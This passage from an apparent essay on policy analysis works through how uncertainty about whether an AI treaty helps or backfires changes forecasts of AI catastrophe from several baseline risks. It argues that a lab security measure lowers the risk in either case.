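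Saltelli and colleagues suggest that wide ranges are unpopular partly because the person who commissioned an analysis may not want to hear that a project could bring large losses as well as large gains. This can tempt modellers to understate the uncertainty in the inputs until the result looks better. Saltelli and colleagues also want auditors to check for inflated uncertainty. That check matters for AI catastrophe forecasts because an opponent of a treaty could make it look indefensible just by exaggerating the worst case.

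If the size of the effect is limited, many conclusions hold for every value of *h*. In the original forecast, if the treaty is certain and can halve or double the odds of catastrophe, the risk is between 11% and 33%, so catastrophe is less likely than not, but the risk is far from negligible. From a 75% baseline, the range is 60% to 86%, so catastrophe is more likely than not whether the treaty lowers or raises the risk. From a 5% baseline, the range is 2.6% to 9.5%.

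The last two ranges are far apart. They would meet only if a response could raise or lower the odds by a factor of about 7.5. Differing views of the treaty therefore can't explain most of the disagreement between two forecasters with baselines of 5% and 75%, unless they expect a drastic response or several responses that share a sign.

It is unclear whether the treaty itself lowers the risk, because its effect could be anywhere from −8.9 to +13.3 points. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) treats the sign as settled only if the whole range lies on one side of zero. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes the general case, in which the possible effects include both positive and negative values and the data can't show whether a policy does good.

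Other policies can lower the risk whether the treaty helps or backfires. Suppose a security measure for AI laboratories halves the odds of catastrophe in either case. The risk is between 11.1% and 33.3% without the measure, and between 5.9% and 20% with it. Although these ranges overlap, *h* has the same value with or without the measure, and at every value the measure lowers the risk, by 5.2 percentage points if the treaty is sure to help and 13.3 if it is sure to harm. A government could therefore adopt the measure without settling whether the treaty would help, provided that the measure doesn't itself make the treaty more likely to fail.
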